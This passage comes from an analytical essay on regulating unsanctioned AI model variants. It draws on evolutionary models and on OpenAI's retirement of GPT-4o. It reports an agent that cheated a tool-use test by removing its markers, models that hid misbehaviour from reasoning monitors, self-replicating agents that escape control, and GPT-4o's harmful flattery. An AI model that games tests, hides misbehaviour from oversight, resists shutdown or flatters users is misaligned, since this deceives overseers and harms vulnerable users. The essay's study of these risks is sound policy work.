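Rana and Singh propose conditions for releasing high-impact agents. An agent would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature and a revocable permission. Developers would run agents in isolated environments, keep independent logs of risky actions, and test whether the agents still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

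These conditions are clearer than a general ban on variants, but the letter does not specify how long a memory must persist to count as heritable, or how much human involvement makes replication no longer autonomous. Regulators would have to set both thresholds, since a firm could otherwise avoid the rules by having an employee approve thousands of copies with one click.

The assessment also depends on what a system can do, not who approved it. A developer's own coding agent could have all five properties, while a hobbyist's fine-tune of a chatbot has three. For systems like the chatbot, multiplying share by gap gives a reasonable estimate of what a variant adds now. For an agent with all five, analysts should report the risk of uncontrolled copying separately, because averaging it with the risks of thousands of harmless fine-tunes would hide it.

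## Predicting what a cut in new variants would do

To judge a limit, analysts need to measure how much unsanctioned variants add to average flattery now and forecast how that average would change if people made, say, a tenth as many variants. A 90 per cent cut wouldn't necessarily remove 90 per cent of the effect, because people take up only the few variants they like best.

### The best of many tries

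Suppose 100 people each fine-tune the same assistant, and users take up only the fine-tune that appeals to them most. If appeal follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 100 fine-tunes will on average be 2.51 standard deviations more appealing than the typical one, and the best of ten will be 1.54 more appealing. Cutting the number of fine-tunes by 90 per cent therefore reduces the best one's advantage by 39 per cent.

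If flattery is also normally distributed and correlates with appeal, the cut reduces the winner's extra flattery by the same 39 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, the winner of 100 flatters 0.75 standard deviations more than the typical fine-tune, and the winner of ten flatters 0.46 more.

The loss depends on how common very appealing variants are. The table shows how much of the winner's advantage disappears under four distributions.

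| Distribution of appeal | Loss from 100 variants to 50 | Loss from 100 variants to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all values within fixed limits equally likely) | 2% | 17% |
| Normal | 10% | 39% |
| Exponential | 16% | 54% |
| Power law (values at least twice as high are a quarter as common) | 33% | 77% |

If appeal has a fixed upper limit, ten tries get close to it. Under the power law, which has a heavy tail, a few extreme variants account for most of the gain, and ten tries will probably miss them.

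Nobody knows which row describes AI variants, and biologists have a similar difficulty with mutations. *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* (Fogle, Nagle and Desai, 2008) explains that some theorists expect the benefits of useful mutations to follow an exponential distribution. Experiments roughly agree, but they rest on few mutations, and the rare ones with very large benefits are especially hard to measure. For AI, the experiments in which narrow fine-tuning raised misaligned answers by about 41 points are only weak evidence of a heavy tail, because the researchers chose harmful training data.

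Fogle and colleagues simulated large asexual populations and varied how rare big mutations were. Individuals with several small mutations could outcompete those with a big one when big mutations were rarer than an exponential distribution implies, but rarely did when big mutations were more common than that. A rule that required approval only for large modifications would therefore work better in a market where large improvements are more common than an exponential distribution implies. Where they are rarer, people could get as far through a series of small changes that the rule exempted.

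### When the effect is proportional

Cutting the supply of new variants has a proportional effect when useful variants are so rare that each one spreads before the next arrives. Desai and Fisher work out when this happens in an asexual population in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*. Here N is the number of individuals, U is the chance that an individual acquires a useful mutation in one generation, and s is the growth advantage from each useful mutation.

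1. Useful mutations appear N × U times per generation.
2. Most of them die out by chance while they are rare. In Desai and Fisher's model, each survives with probability s, so a successful mutation arrives about once every 1/(NUs) generations.
3. A successful mutation takes about ln(Ns)/s generations to spread through most of the population.
4. If spreading takes much less time than waiting, mutations spread one at a time. Each raises the population's growth rate by s, so the growth rate rises by NUs² per generation on average.

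Under these conditions, halving U halves the speed of adaptation. The classical model of bacterial evolution assumed that useful mutations were this rare, as Sniegowski and Gerrish (2010) recount in *Beneficial mutations and the dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*. But many experiments with microbes clearly violate this assumption, according to *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*.

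When useful mutations are common, several lineages spread at once and compete with one another. Desai and Fisher estimate that the growth rate then rises by about 2s² ln(Ns)/[ln(s/U)]² per generation, where N is the population size, s is the growth advantage from each mutation, and U is the rate of useful mutations per individual. For example, a population might have ten million bacteria, with each useful mutation raising growth by 2 per cent. If one individual in 100,000 acquires such a mutation in each generation, cutting the mutation rate by 90 per cent slows adaptation by only 41 per cent. If the rate starts at one in ten billion, the same cut slows adaptation by 90 per cent.

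De Visser and colleagues tested how the supply of mutations affects the speed of adaptation in the bacterium *E. coli* in *Diminishing Returns from Mutation Supply Rate in Asexual Populations* (1999). Speed was proportional to supply only in populations that were small or initially well adapted. In the other populations, a larger supply brought diminishing returns.

The effect of a cut in new AI variants depends on how often variants that could spread widely appear, compared with how long they take to spread. By the earlier formula, a variant with an advantage of 0.3 per month needs 23 months to go from 1 to 90 per cent of use. If such variants appeared once in 20 years, blocking half of them would roughly halve their long-run effect. If one appeared every month, more than 20 would be competing at once, and those that a limit didn't block would soon take the place of those it did. The 180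 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day don't show which case applies, because most fine-tunes never gain many users.

Merges complicate the comparison with bacteria. Without sex, two useful mutations in separate lineages can't both take over, so at least one is lost. Sex can bring them together in one individual, and a merge can similarly combine two popular fine-tunes. Fewer improvements are then lost, so a cut in new variants would probably slow improvement more than it would without merges. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* notes that such recombination plays no role when only one useful mutation is spreading at a time. A ban on merges alone would likewise have little effect in a market where popular variants were rare.

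The effect of a limit also depends on which models the variants are built from. In Desai and Fisher's model with common mutations, nearly all useful mutations occur in individuals whose descendants will soon lose to fitter rivals. Only mutations in the few fittest individuals affect the long run. By analogy, a fine-tune of an obsolete model will probably disappear along with its parent. A limit that covered only derivatives of the leading models might therefore achieve almost as much as one that covered everything, and a limit that stopped nine variants in ten might achieve very little if it let those derivatives through.

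Desai and Fisher's theory also supports the case for a limit. In their model, selection uses up variation so quickly that adaptation would stop without new mutations. Because additional mutations bring diminishing returns, each further cut slows adaptation more than the one before. But a limit that exempts sanctioned versions can't stop new differences entirely. Its effect would also be delayed, because a new variant adds little to the population's variation until it has gained a substantial share.

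### One variant over twenty years

The market of A, B and C shows the delay. Suppose their use keeps growing or shrinking at the same yearly rates as before, and nobody updates them. An unsanctioned fine-tune, D (unrelated to the D in the earlier example), then enters with about 1 per cent of use. It flatters in 90 per cent of its replies, and its use grows by half every year. The last two columns show how much of the rise above the starting average of 0.34 a perfect ban on D would prevent.

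| Years elapsed | D's share | Average flattery with D | Average flattery without D | Points prevented | Proportion of rise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.479 | 0.452 | 2.7 | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.615 | 0.544 | 7.0 | 26% |
| 20 | 65% | 0.794 | 0.595 | 19.9 | 44% |
| Eventually | 100% | 0.900 | 0.600 | 30.0 | 54% |

The first-year percentage is high only because the total rise is so small. The number of points the ban takes off the rise grows every year. Even so, over half of the rise at year 20 would have happened without D, because users were already moving to C. The objection to limits therefore holds in this market for any period a regulator would normally plan for. The advocate's strongest point is that a ban lowers the eventual ceiling from 0.9 to 0.6.

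A partial limit would mostly delay D's spread. Suppose D is ten identical fine-tunes by different people, and the limit stops nine of them. The remaining one starts with a tenth of D's use, so it overtakes C after 29 years instead of 16. By year 20, the limit has prevented 15 of the 20 points that a perfect ban would have prevented, but in the end it prevents none. Approval delays work the same way. If D's maker had to wait five years to release it, and it still started with 1 per cent of use, average flattery at year 20 would be 0.67 instead of 0.79.

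Analysts could test forecasts like these on past data. Using a platform's usage records, they could delete a random 90% of the variants released in one year, reassign those variants' users to the parent models, and recalculate the average for later years. They would also have to delete everything descended from the deleted variants, and the result would still depend on a guess about where the users would have gone.

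### Agents that search for their own improvements

People made all the variants in these examples. Lo and Zhao also consider agents that generate and test variants of themselves, and compare this with two slower kinds of evolution. Their estimates of 145, 22 and 6.2 generations to adapt come from a simple gamble.

In each generation, every individual chooses one of two actions. Chance then determines which action succeeds, and the individuals that chose the other one leave no offspring. A lineage whose members all make the same choice will eventually die out. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one that splits its members in proportion to each action's chance of success. Lo and Zhao permanently change one action's chance from 40 to 60 per cent, while nearly all individuals still behave as the old odds required. They then compare three ways of adapting:

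- **Darwinian evolution:** only the lineages' shares of the population change.
- **Lamarckian evolution:** inherited learning also closes a fixed fraction, λ, of the gap between a lineage's behaviour and the best behaviour in each generation.
- **Agent-directed evolution:** before learning, an agent generates n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ, and an evaluator keeps the best one.

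Lo and Zhao measure progress by how much growth the population loses through its outdated behaviour. In the long run, this loss shrinks exponentially. The rate is 2Δ under Darwinian evolution, where Δ is the growth advantage of the adapted lineage, and −2 ln(1 − λ) under Lamarckian evolution, where λ measures how well individuals learn. Under agent-directed evolution, it is the Lamarckian rate plus 2G, where G is the gain from search. In the main example, where λ is 0.1, ρ is 0.5 and agents try one variant per generation, the rates are 0.16 (Darwinian), 0.21 (Lamarckian) and 0.82 (agent-directed). If λ were below about 0.08, Darwinian evolution would be faster than Lamarckian in the long run.

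The gain from search, G, depends on the largest share of the gap that a single variant can close, ρ. If one variant can close the whole gap (ρ = 1), G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for n variants. This sum has no upper limit, but each further variant adds less to it. If ρ is below 1, G cannot exceed −ln(1 − ρ).

| Variants per generation | Gain from search, G, when ρ = 1 | Gain from search, G, when ρ = 0.5 |
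|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 0.69 |

Cutting 100 variants to ten reduces the gain by 44 per cent when ρ is 1, but by only 11 per cent when ρ is 0.5. Going from one variant to none eliminates the gain. This is why removing nine variants in ten changed Lo and Zhao's adaptation times so little, while removing the last one changed them so much.

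These small losses depend on the assumption that every variant is an improvement, which favours the objection. Real modifications often fail. If only one try in a thousand produced any improvement, 100 tries would succeed at least once in about 10 per cent of generations, and ten tries in about 1 per cent. The cut would then slow improvement almost in proportion to its size.

A limit could also reduce the number of variants by making each one more expensive, for example through a licence fee. Lo and Zhao calculate the number of variants that lets an agent adapt at the lowest cost. When λ is 0.1 and a variant costs a twentieth as much as a generation of learning, that number is nine if ρ is 1, five if it is 0.5 and three if it is 0.2. A higher cost per variant can lower these numbers but never raises them. An agent that cares only about speed, however, would try as many variants as its resources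 allowed. Lo and Zhao's real example is OpenAI, which used roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem. A fee would deter such a developer less than one trying to minimise costs.

### Search towards the wrong target

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage whose evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour approaches that behaviour just as fast as it would have approached the right one. Its measured performance keeps improving, but it continues to grow more slowly than it would with the right behaviour. The population can recover only because a lineage that already behaves correctly grows slightly faster and gradually replaces it.

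Their formulas show how slow this recovery can be. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose an action 60 per cent of the time, but the evaluator rewards choosing it 70 per cent of the time. The misguided lineage moves from 40 per cent to 70 per cent, which is closer to the best behaviour, so its growth disadvantage falls from 0.081 to 0.023 per generation. A correct lineage that starts at a ten-thousandth of its size then needs about 410 generations to catch up, compared with 114 if the misguided lineage had not changed.

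If the evaluator rewards 90 per cent instead, the misguided lineage becomes worse than it was at the start. Its disadvantage rises to 0.311, and the correct lineage catches up in about 30 generations.

A limit on search therefore helps when the evaluator's target is badly wrong, because it prevents a larger loss, but when the target is only slightly wrong, it prolongs the old behaviour, which was worse. "Worse" here means only slower growth, which may differ from what is bad for people. If customers reward flattery, the fastest-growing behaviour may be the one a regulator wants to discourage, and selection won't correct it.

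Lo and Zhao describe an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score on a test for tool use that the agent had made up, by removing the markers the test relied on. If the system had tried fewer variants, it would have been less likely to find this trick, but the test would have been just as easy to cheat. Lo and Zhao mainly call for independent evaluation and human oversight. They add that limiting the scale of autonomous search, or restricting the deployment of unverified improvements, may also become necessary.

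### Eicher's simulations, level by level

Eicher starts with imperfect tests, on which deceptive beliefs score well even though they do harm. He adds features over five levels, so readers can compare what happens with and without mutation.

The first three levels have no mutation, so each offspring has exactly its parent's beliefs. At level 0, Eicher varies how closely test scores track true value. When the two are unrelated, about 35 per cent of beliefs are deceptive at the end, up from an expected quarter at the start. When scores match true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remain. Stronger selection brings populations to their final state sooner but barely changes the final share of deceptive beliefs, which is between 19 and 21 per cent. At level 1, Eicher varies both settings together and finds broadly the same pattern.

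Level 2 draws beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters, and the benign and deceptive clusters have the same average test score. When half the starting pool comes from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs make up 55 per cent of the final total. With equal numbers from each cluster, the models' average true value ends at about zero.

Level 3 adds mutation, which raises the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96 under strong selection. Eicher also tries tests whose questions pick up similar beliefs together. These make little difference alone, with a score of 0.71, but adding mutation raises it to 0.99. With mutation, true value falls from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection, close to the level 2 range of −0.048 to −0.080 without mutation. Blocking mutation would therefore have kept test scores lower without making the models much better or worse for the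 world.

Level 4 allows the tests and the evaluators to change as well. Eicher compares each scenario with a baseline that has no mutation and fixed tests:

- **Mutation alone** raised test scores by 0.150, the largest gain of any scenario.
- **Adaptive tests alone**, which target common deceptive beliefs, left scores about the same and lowered true value by 0.060.
- **Improving evaluators alone**, whose scores gradually track true value more closely, cut deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. They also lowered test scores by 0.101, which Eicher considers economically destructive.
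- **All three together** cut deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no significant change in test scores.

Eicher argues that mutation supplies variety, adaptive tests maintain selection pressure, and better evaluators direct that pressure towards the right trait. If he is right, a limit on new variants could prevent a population from improving even when its tests were good. But he never combined adaptive tests and improving evaluators without mutation, so the results don't show that mutation was necessary. Improving the evaluators reduced deception even without mutation, though by about half as much and with lower scores.

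Mutation in these simulations also covers much more than unsanctioned variants. Eicher's examples include fine-tuning, changes to the mix of training data and training on human feedback, all of which developers use to make their own new versions. A run without mutation is therefore closer to a freeze on all new models than to a limit that exempts approved ones.

### When a limit blocks a repair

An outsider's fine-tune can also improve conduct. Suppose an unsanctioned fine-tune called F joins A, B and C in place of D. It has the same starting use and growth as D but flatters in only 10 per cent of its replies. At year 20, average flattery is 0.27 with F and 0.60 without it. Banning F would therefore raise average flattery by 32 percentage points, whereas banning D would prevent a rise of 20. The effect of F is larger because C, which would otherwise take over the market, already flatters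 in 60 per cent of its replies, so flattery has more room to fall than to rise.

Suppose that one fast-growing variant will appear and the limit will block it, whichever kind it is. The limit lowers expected flattery at year 20 only if the variant has more than a 62 per cent chance of resembling D. At year 5 the threshold is only 44 per cent, because average flattery is still lower and has further to rise.

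That chance depends largely on whether users prefer the more flattering of two equally capable assistants. Fast-growing variants will tend to resemble D if users do, and F if users prefer the less flattering one, as in the market of K, L, M and N.

A licensing body could try to approve F and refuse D, but it would need a test that measured flattery even when users enjoyed it. If approval took five years and F then entered with 1 per cent of use, the delay would raise average flattery at year 20 from 0.27 to 0.48.

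## Choosing which part of the process to limit

Besides limiting unsanctioned variants, regulators and developers can slow a value change by reviewing approved versions before release, slowing releases, withdrawing models already in use, or changing what buyers and users reward. The table shows how much each measure, if it worked as intended, would reduce the first year's 4.55-point rise in the market of A, B and C.

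| Measure | What it acts on | Assumed result | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict unsanctioned variants | Variants' share of use and their gap from their parents | Nobody uses a variant | 0.3 |
| Review approved versions | Transmission change | A's update fails the review | 2.25 |
| Slow the pace of releases | Transmission change | A's update waits until next year | 2.25, returning next year |
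| Withdraw an existing model | Standing variation | C disappears on 1 January, and its users split between A and B in proportion to their shares | 7.25 |
| Change what people reward | Selection among released models and among candidates | Shares stay the same, and A's developer releases a typical candidate | 3.25 |

Withdrawing C removes more than the whole rise because average flattery drops as soon as C's users move to A and B. It is also easier than changing what users reward, since a developer can withdraw a model in a day but no one can directly control what users enjoy. But if a campaign to change what people reward achieved even a tenth of the 3.25 points, it would do slightly more in this market than a perfect ban on variants.

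### Variants, reviews and release dates

Google's Gemma licence is a mild restriction on variants, though Laufer and colleagues found derivatives whose licences omit its terms. A stricter limit would also block useful fine-tunes, including ones that correct faults in the parent model. Such a limit is failing if fewer variants are registered but people use modified models as much as before.

Before release, reviewers compare each candidate with a fixed standard and reject those that do worse, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers then lose the rejected version's other improvements. Müller and colleagues warn of a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how well people can control it, so reviewers will often have to reject the more useful candidate. The review has stopped working if approved versions keep passing the same tests while independent testers find worse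 behavior on new tasks.

Slower releases give testers and users more time to find faults before the next version arrives. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra incidentally did this by delaying the next release from October to November. Slower releases also delay improvements, and selection continues because users have longer to move between existing models. Developers can defeat the purpose by saving up their changes for one release. One update that adds 5 points of flattery has the same effect as two that each add 2.5, so larger differences between successive releases are a warning sign.

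### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT is an example of a developer removing a model that some people strongly prefer. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest of any model in a comparison that excluded ChatGPT's original model.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes saying GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and described crying all morning. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back.

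In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #keep4o campaign. About 13 per cent described relying on the model for work, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most users felt.

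GPT-4o returned as an option for paying customers, but from September, according to Wu, ChatGPT could switch a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and most use had moved to GPT-5.2. The Decoder pointed out that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. More people would have chosen GPT-4o if OpenAI had not already made another model the default and restricted access to the old one.

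OpenAI had learned that some of the remaining users relied on GPT-4o for creative ideas and preferred its warmth. Others had built romantic relationships with the personas it played. Four days after the retirement, Small (2026) reported that over 21,000 people had signed a petition to save the model. Altman had earlier promised to keep it for paying adults, and he said that some users loved it and that it had harmed others.

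Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. Of the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3 per cent were mainly about alternatives. These percentages are provisional because Wu used a language model to classify most of the posts and has so far checked only some of its classifications.

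The replacements were GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped both, and that it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm and a choice of styles such as "Friendly". A week before the announcement, it also made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. OpenAI soon removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

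Software developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects models to other programs. However, Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

### What the withdrawal changed

By February, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using GPT-4o, so removing it could not have changed average flattery much. Even if GPT-4o had flattered in every reply and the other models never had, the average across users would have fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. The first removal, in August 2025, could have changed the average far more because GPT-4o was then the default, but it met enough resistance that OpenAI reversed it within days. A developer can withdraw a model more easily after moving most of its users to other models, but by then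 the withdrawal has little effect.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an automated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, reports eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The summary attributes the model's retirement to the lawsuits, but OpenAI's announcement attributes it to improved replacements and low use. If the allegations are true, the people who most wanted to keep the model may have included some of those it was most likely to harm.

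*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That would be selection in the sense used here, since models that people become attached to would stay in use longer. Such opposition kept GPT-4o in use for another six months, although the model had no ability to plan for its own survival.

Users also still wanted GPT-4o's warmth after OpenAI withdrew the model, and OpenAI built some of it into the successors. Warmth is different from flattery, and OpenAI published no comparison of how often each version flattered. If the successors flatter as much as GPT-4o did, the withdrawal moved the trait to new models without reducing it. Testers could check by giving GPT-4o and its replacements the same conversations, because the old version is still available in the API.

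Withdrawing a model can also create demand for variants. The #keep4o community demanded that OpenAI publish the weights of the affected models, which would have let anyone copy and fine-tune them, and OpenAI could not have recalled the copies. In the example market, suppose all of C's users moved to unsanctioned copies when C was withdrawn, and these copies flattered in 70 per cent of replies instead of C's 60. Average flattery would end the year about 2.5 points higher than if C had stayed on sale.

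Longer notice reduces disruption for people who have built work around a model. ChatGPT's users had about two weeks' notice, while software developers had six months before OpenAI removed a group of audio models, according to its *Deprecations* page. But if a model is doing harm, longer notice also prolongs the harm.

### When selection favours helpful AI

The remaining measure, changing what people reward, leaves models on the market but gives better ones an advantage. The lawsuits over GPT-4o could do this by making it expensive to please users in harmful ways. But lawsuits come only after the harm, and they could make developers too cautious. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it was already promising to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy replies. A reward is failing if models get better at whatever earns it but not in ordinary use.

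In Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence, people restore AI systems after shocks, and the model shows when this support favours helpful behaviour in the long run. A system that helps gives up a fraction c of the resources it could use to multiply, and each generation brings a shock with probability p. People restore helpful systems with probability s and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their support. AI may also be able to restore itself, and h is that ability as a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

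Helping works like insurance against shocks, and the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a share of helpful systems equal to:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

The formula applies when s is above one half. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. If people restore both kinds equally often, selection favours giving no help. The table uses a 5 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent penalty for helping.

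| Accuracy of people's support (s) | AI can't restore itself (h = 0) | h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Helpful conduct spreads only if people direct their support accurately and AI still depends on them. Lo and Zhao show two ways AI could become less dependent. A lineage could put resources into restoring itself, and if that protected it more than helping did, selection would switch entirely from helping to self-reliance. The AI population could also grow so large that people's limited capacity to restore systems became negligible for each one, and helpful conduct could then disappear without any new technology.

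Restoration after a shock is a weak incentive because shocks are rare. People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, and if the extra reward makes up for what a system loses by helping, selection favours systems that always help. If people identify helpful systems with 90 per cent accuracy and helping takes 10 per cent of a system's normal output, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of that output is enough.

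### Who pays for accurate judgement

Telling helpful AI from unhelpful AI takes effort, and people who make no effort may benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao therefore treat accurate judgement as a public good. In their model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, evaluators die out, accurate judgement is lost, and selection stops favouring helpful AI. If evaluators keep part of the benefit for themselves, evaluation can survive, but only when enough people already do it to change how AI behaves.

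Buyers in a market have a similar problem. Suppose it costs £50,000 to test a coding agent for concealed errors, and publishing the results would lead its developer to fix the fault. If the fix saved each of 100 customers £2,000, the total saving would be £200,000, four times the cost of the test, but no single customer would gain by paying for it alone. A public testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute can pay instead.

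What penalties can achieve also depends on how accurately evaluators judge systems. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under a rule that reduces the growth of any system that evaluators judge unhelpful. The first type stays unhelpful despite the penalty. The second helps, which reduces its growth by 10 per cent. The third loses 15 per cent of its growth by looking helpful without helping, and the fourth loses 20 per cent by spreading through channels that people don't control. Evaluators misjudge the first two types 10 per cent of the time and never catch the other two. The table shows each type's growth as a fraction of what an unpenalised, unhelpful system would achieve.

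| Penalty | Unhelpful | Helpful | Only looks helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A 10 per cent penalty is too weak to make helping worthwhile. At 90 per cent, mistaken penalties slow helpful systems so much that systems that only look helpful grow faster. If evaluators made half as many mistakes, no penalty would be too strong in this example, so improving evaluation should come before increasing penalties.

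Lo and Zhao also cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Heavy fines could similarly lead makers of unsanctioned variants to disguise a modified model as the original.

### After the restrictions end

Lo and Zhao's simulation of lifted penalties shows that gains made under restrictions can erode once the restrictions end. They erode faster if people support helpful and unhelpful systems equally. If helping reduces reproductive success by 5 per cent per generation and shocks are rare, the ratio of a fully helpful lineage's size to an unhelpful one's falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 AI generations.

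The outcome also depends on which types remain. When rewards no longer favour helping, the population moves towards the least helpful type still present, and it can't become less helpful than that unless a worse variant is introduced. If people had removed the worst types while restrictions were in force, a lasting limit on new variants would preserve some of the gain, while a temporary limit would only delay the loss.

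### How well the model fits today's market

The restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 loosely resembles a recovery from a shock, in that people's support brought back a model that had disappeared. Its supporters valued its warmth and usefulness, but the lawsuits allege that its agreeable manner did serious harm. Under Lo and Zhao's formula, support is accurate only if it goes to conduct that benefits people. If users reward flattery because it feels like help, greater loyalty to their favourite models will not make their support more accurate.

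Today's AI companies still rely on people for revenue, chips and electricity, so AI's ability to restore itself is small. Accuracy is the weaker of the two conditions for now. People also provide most of this support in normal times, through subscriptions and contracts, which makes the market more favourable to helpful conduct than the model with restoration alone. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values. With restoration alone, selection favoured enough helpful conduct for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward worth a fifth of normal output raised that to 36.4 per cent. They chose the ranges for illustration, so neither figure is a probability.

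Other assumptions of the model fit AI less well. In the model, some copies of an AI system can help while others don't, but OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 changed GPT-4o for all its users. If all copies in a lineage act alike, selection favours either constant help or none, and a lower level of self-reliance is enough to eliminate help. The number of evaluators in the model also changes over human generations of 25 to 30 years. A firm can stop testing its AI tools next month, so accurate judgement could disappear from a market much faster. It could also recover faster, for instance if a government began paying for tests.

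### Judging a proposed limit

A regulator can judge a proposed limit in five steps:

1. Choose the trait, the unit, the measure of use and the people whose choices matter before looking at the data.
2. Divide the past change, in points, among selection, approved updates, new entrants and unsanctioned variants. Record where each recent model came from.
3. Forecast the next few years with and without the limit, assuming realistic enforcement. Include where users of blocked variants would go and which improvements the limit would block.
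4. Make the same forecast for the other four measures, at about the same cost.
5. Before the chosen measure begins, decide what result would show that it was failing, and when to check.

For ordinary models that people choose and run, limiting variants should come first when these conditions hold together:

- Released models and planned updates already do well on the trait, so variants are the main way it could get worse.
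- Users prefer the more harmful of two equally capable models, so the variants that spread are more likely to do harm than to correct it.
- Enforcement can stop nearly all the variants likely to spread, including those built on the leading models.
- People could not easily recall a harmful variant later.

The market of A, B and C does not meet the first condition, because C already flatters in 60 per cent of its replies and A's developer is making A worse. A regulator in this market should first review A's update and try to move users away from C.

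Agents that can copy themselves and obtain computing power without permission are an exception, because their current share is a poor guide to the danger they pose. Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, people should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. That is a good reason to stop such agents before release, whether or not a developer has approved them.
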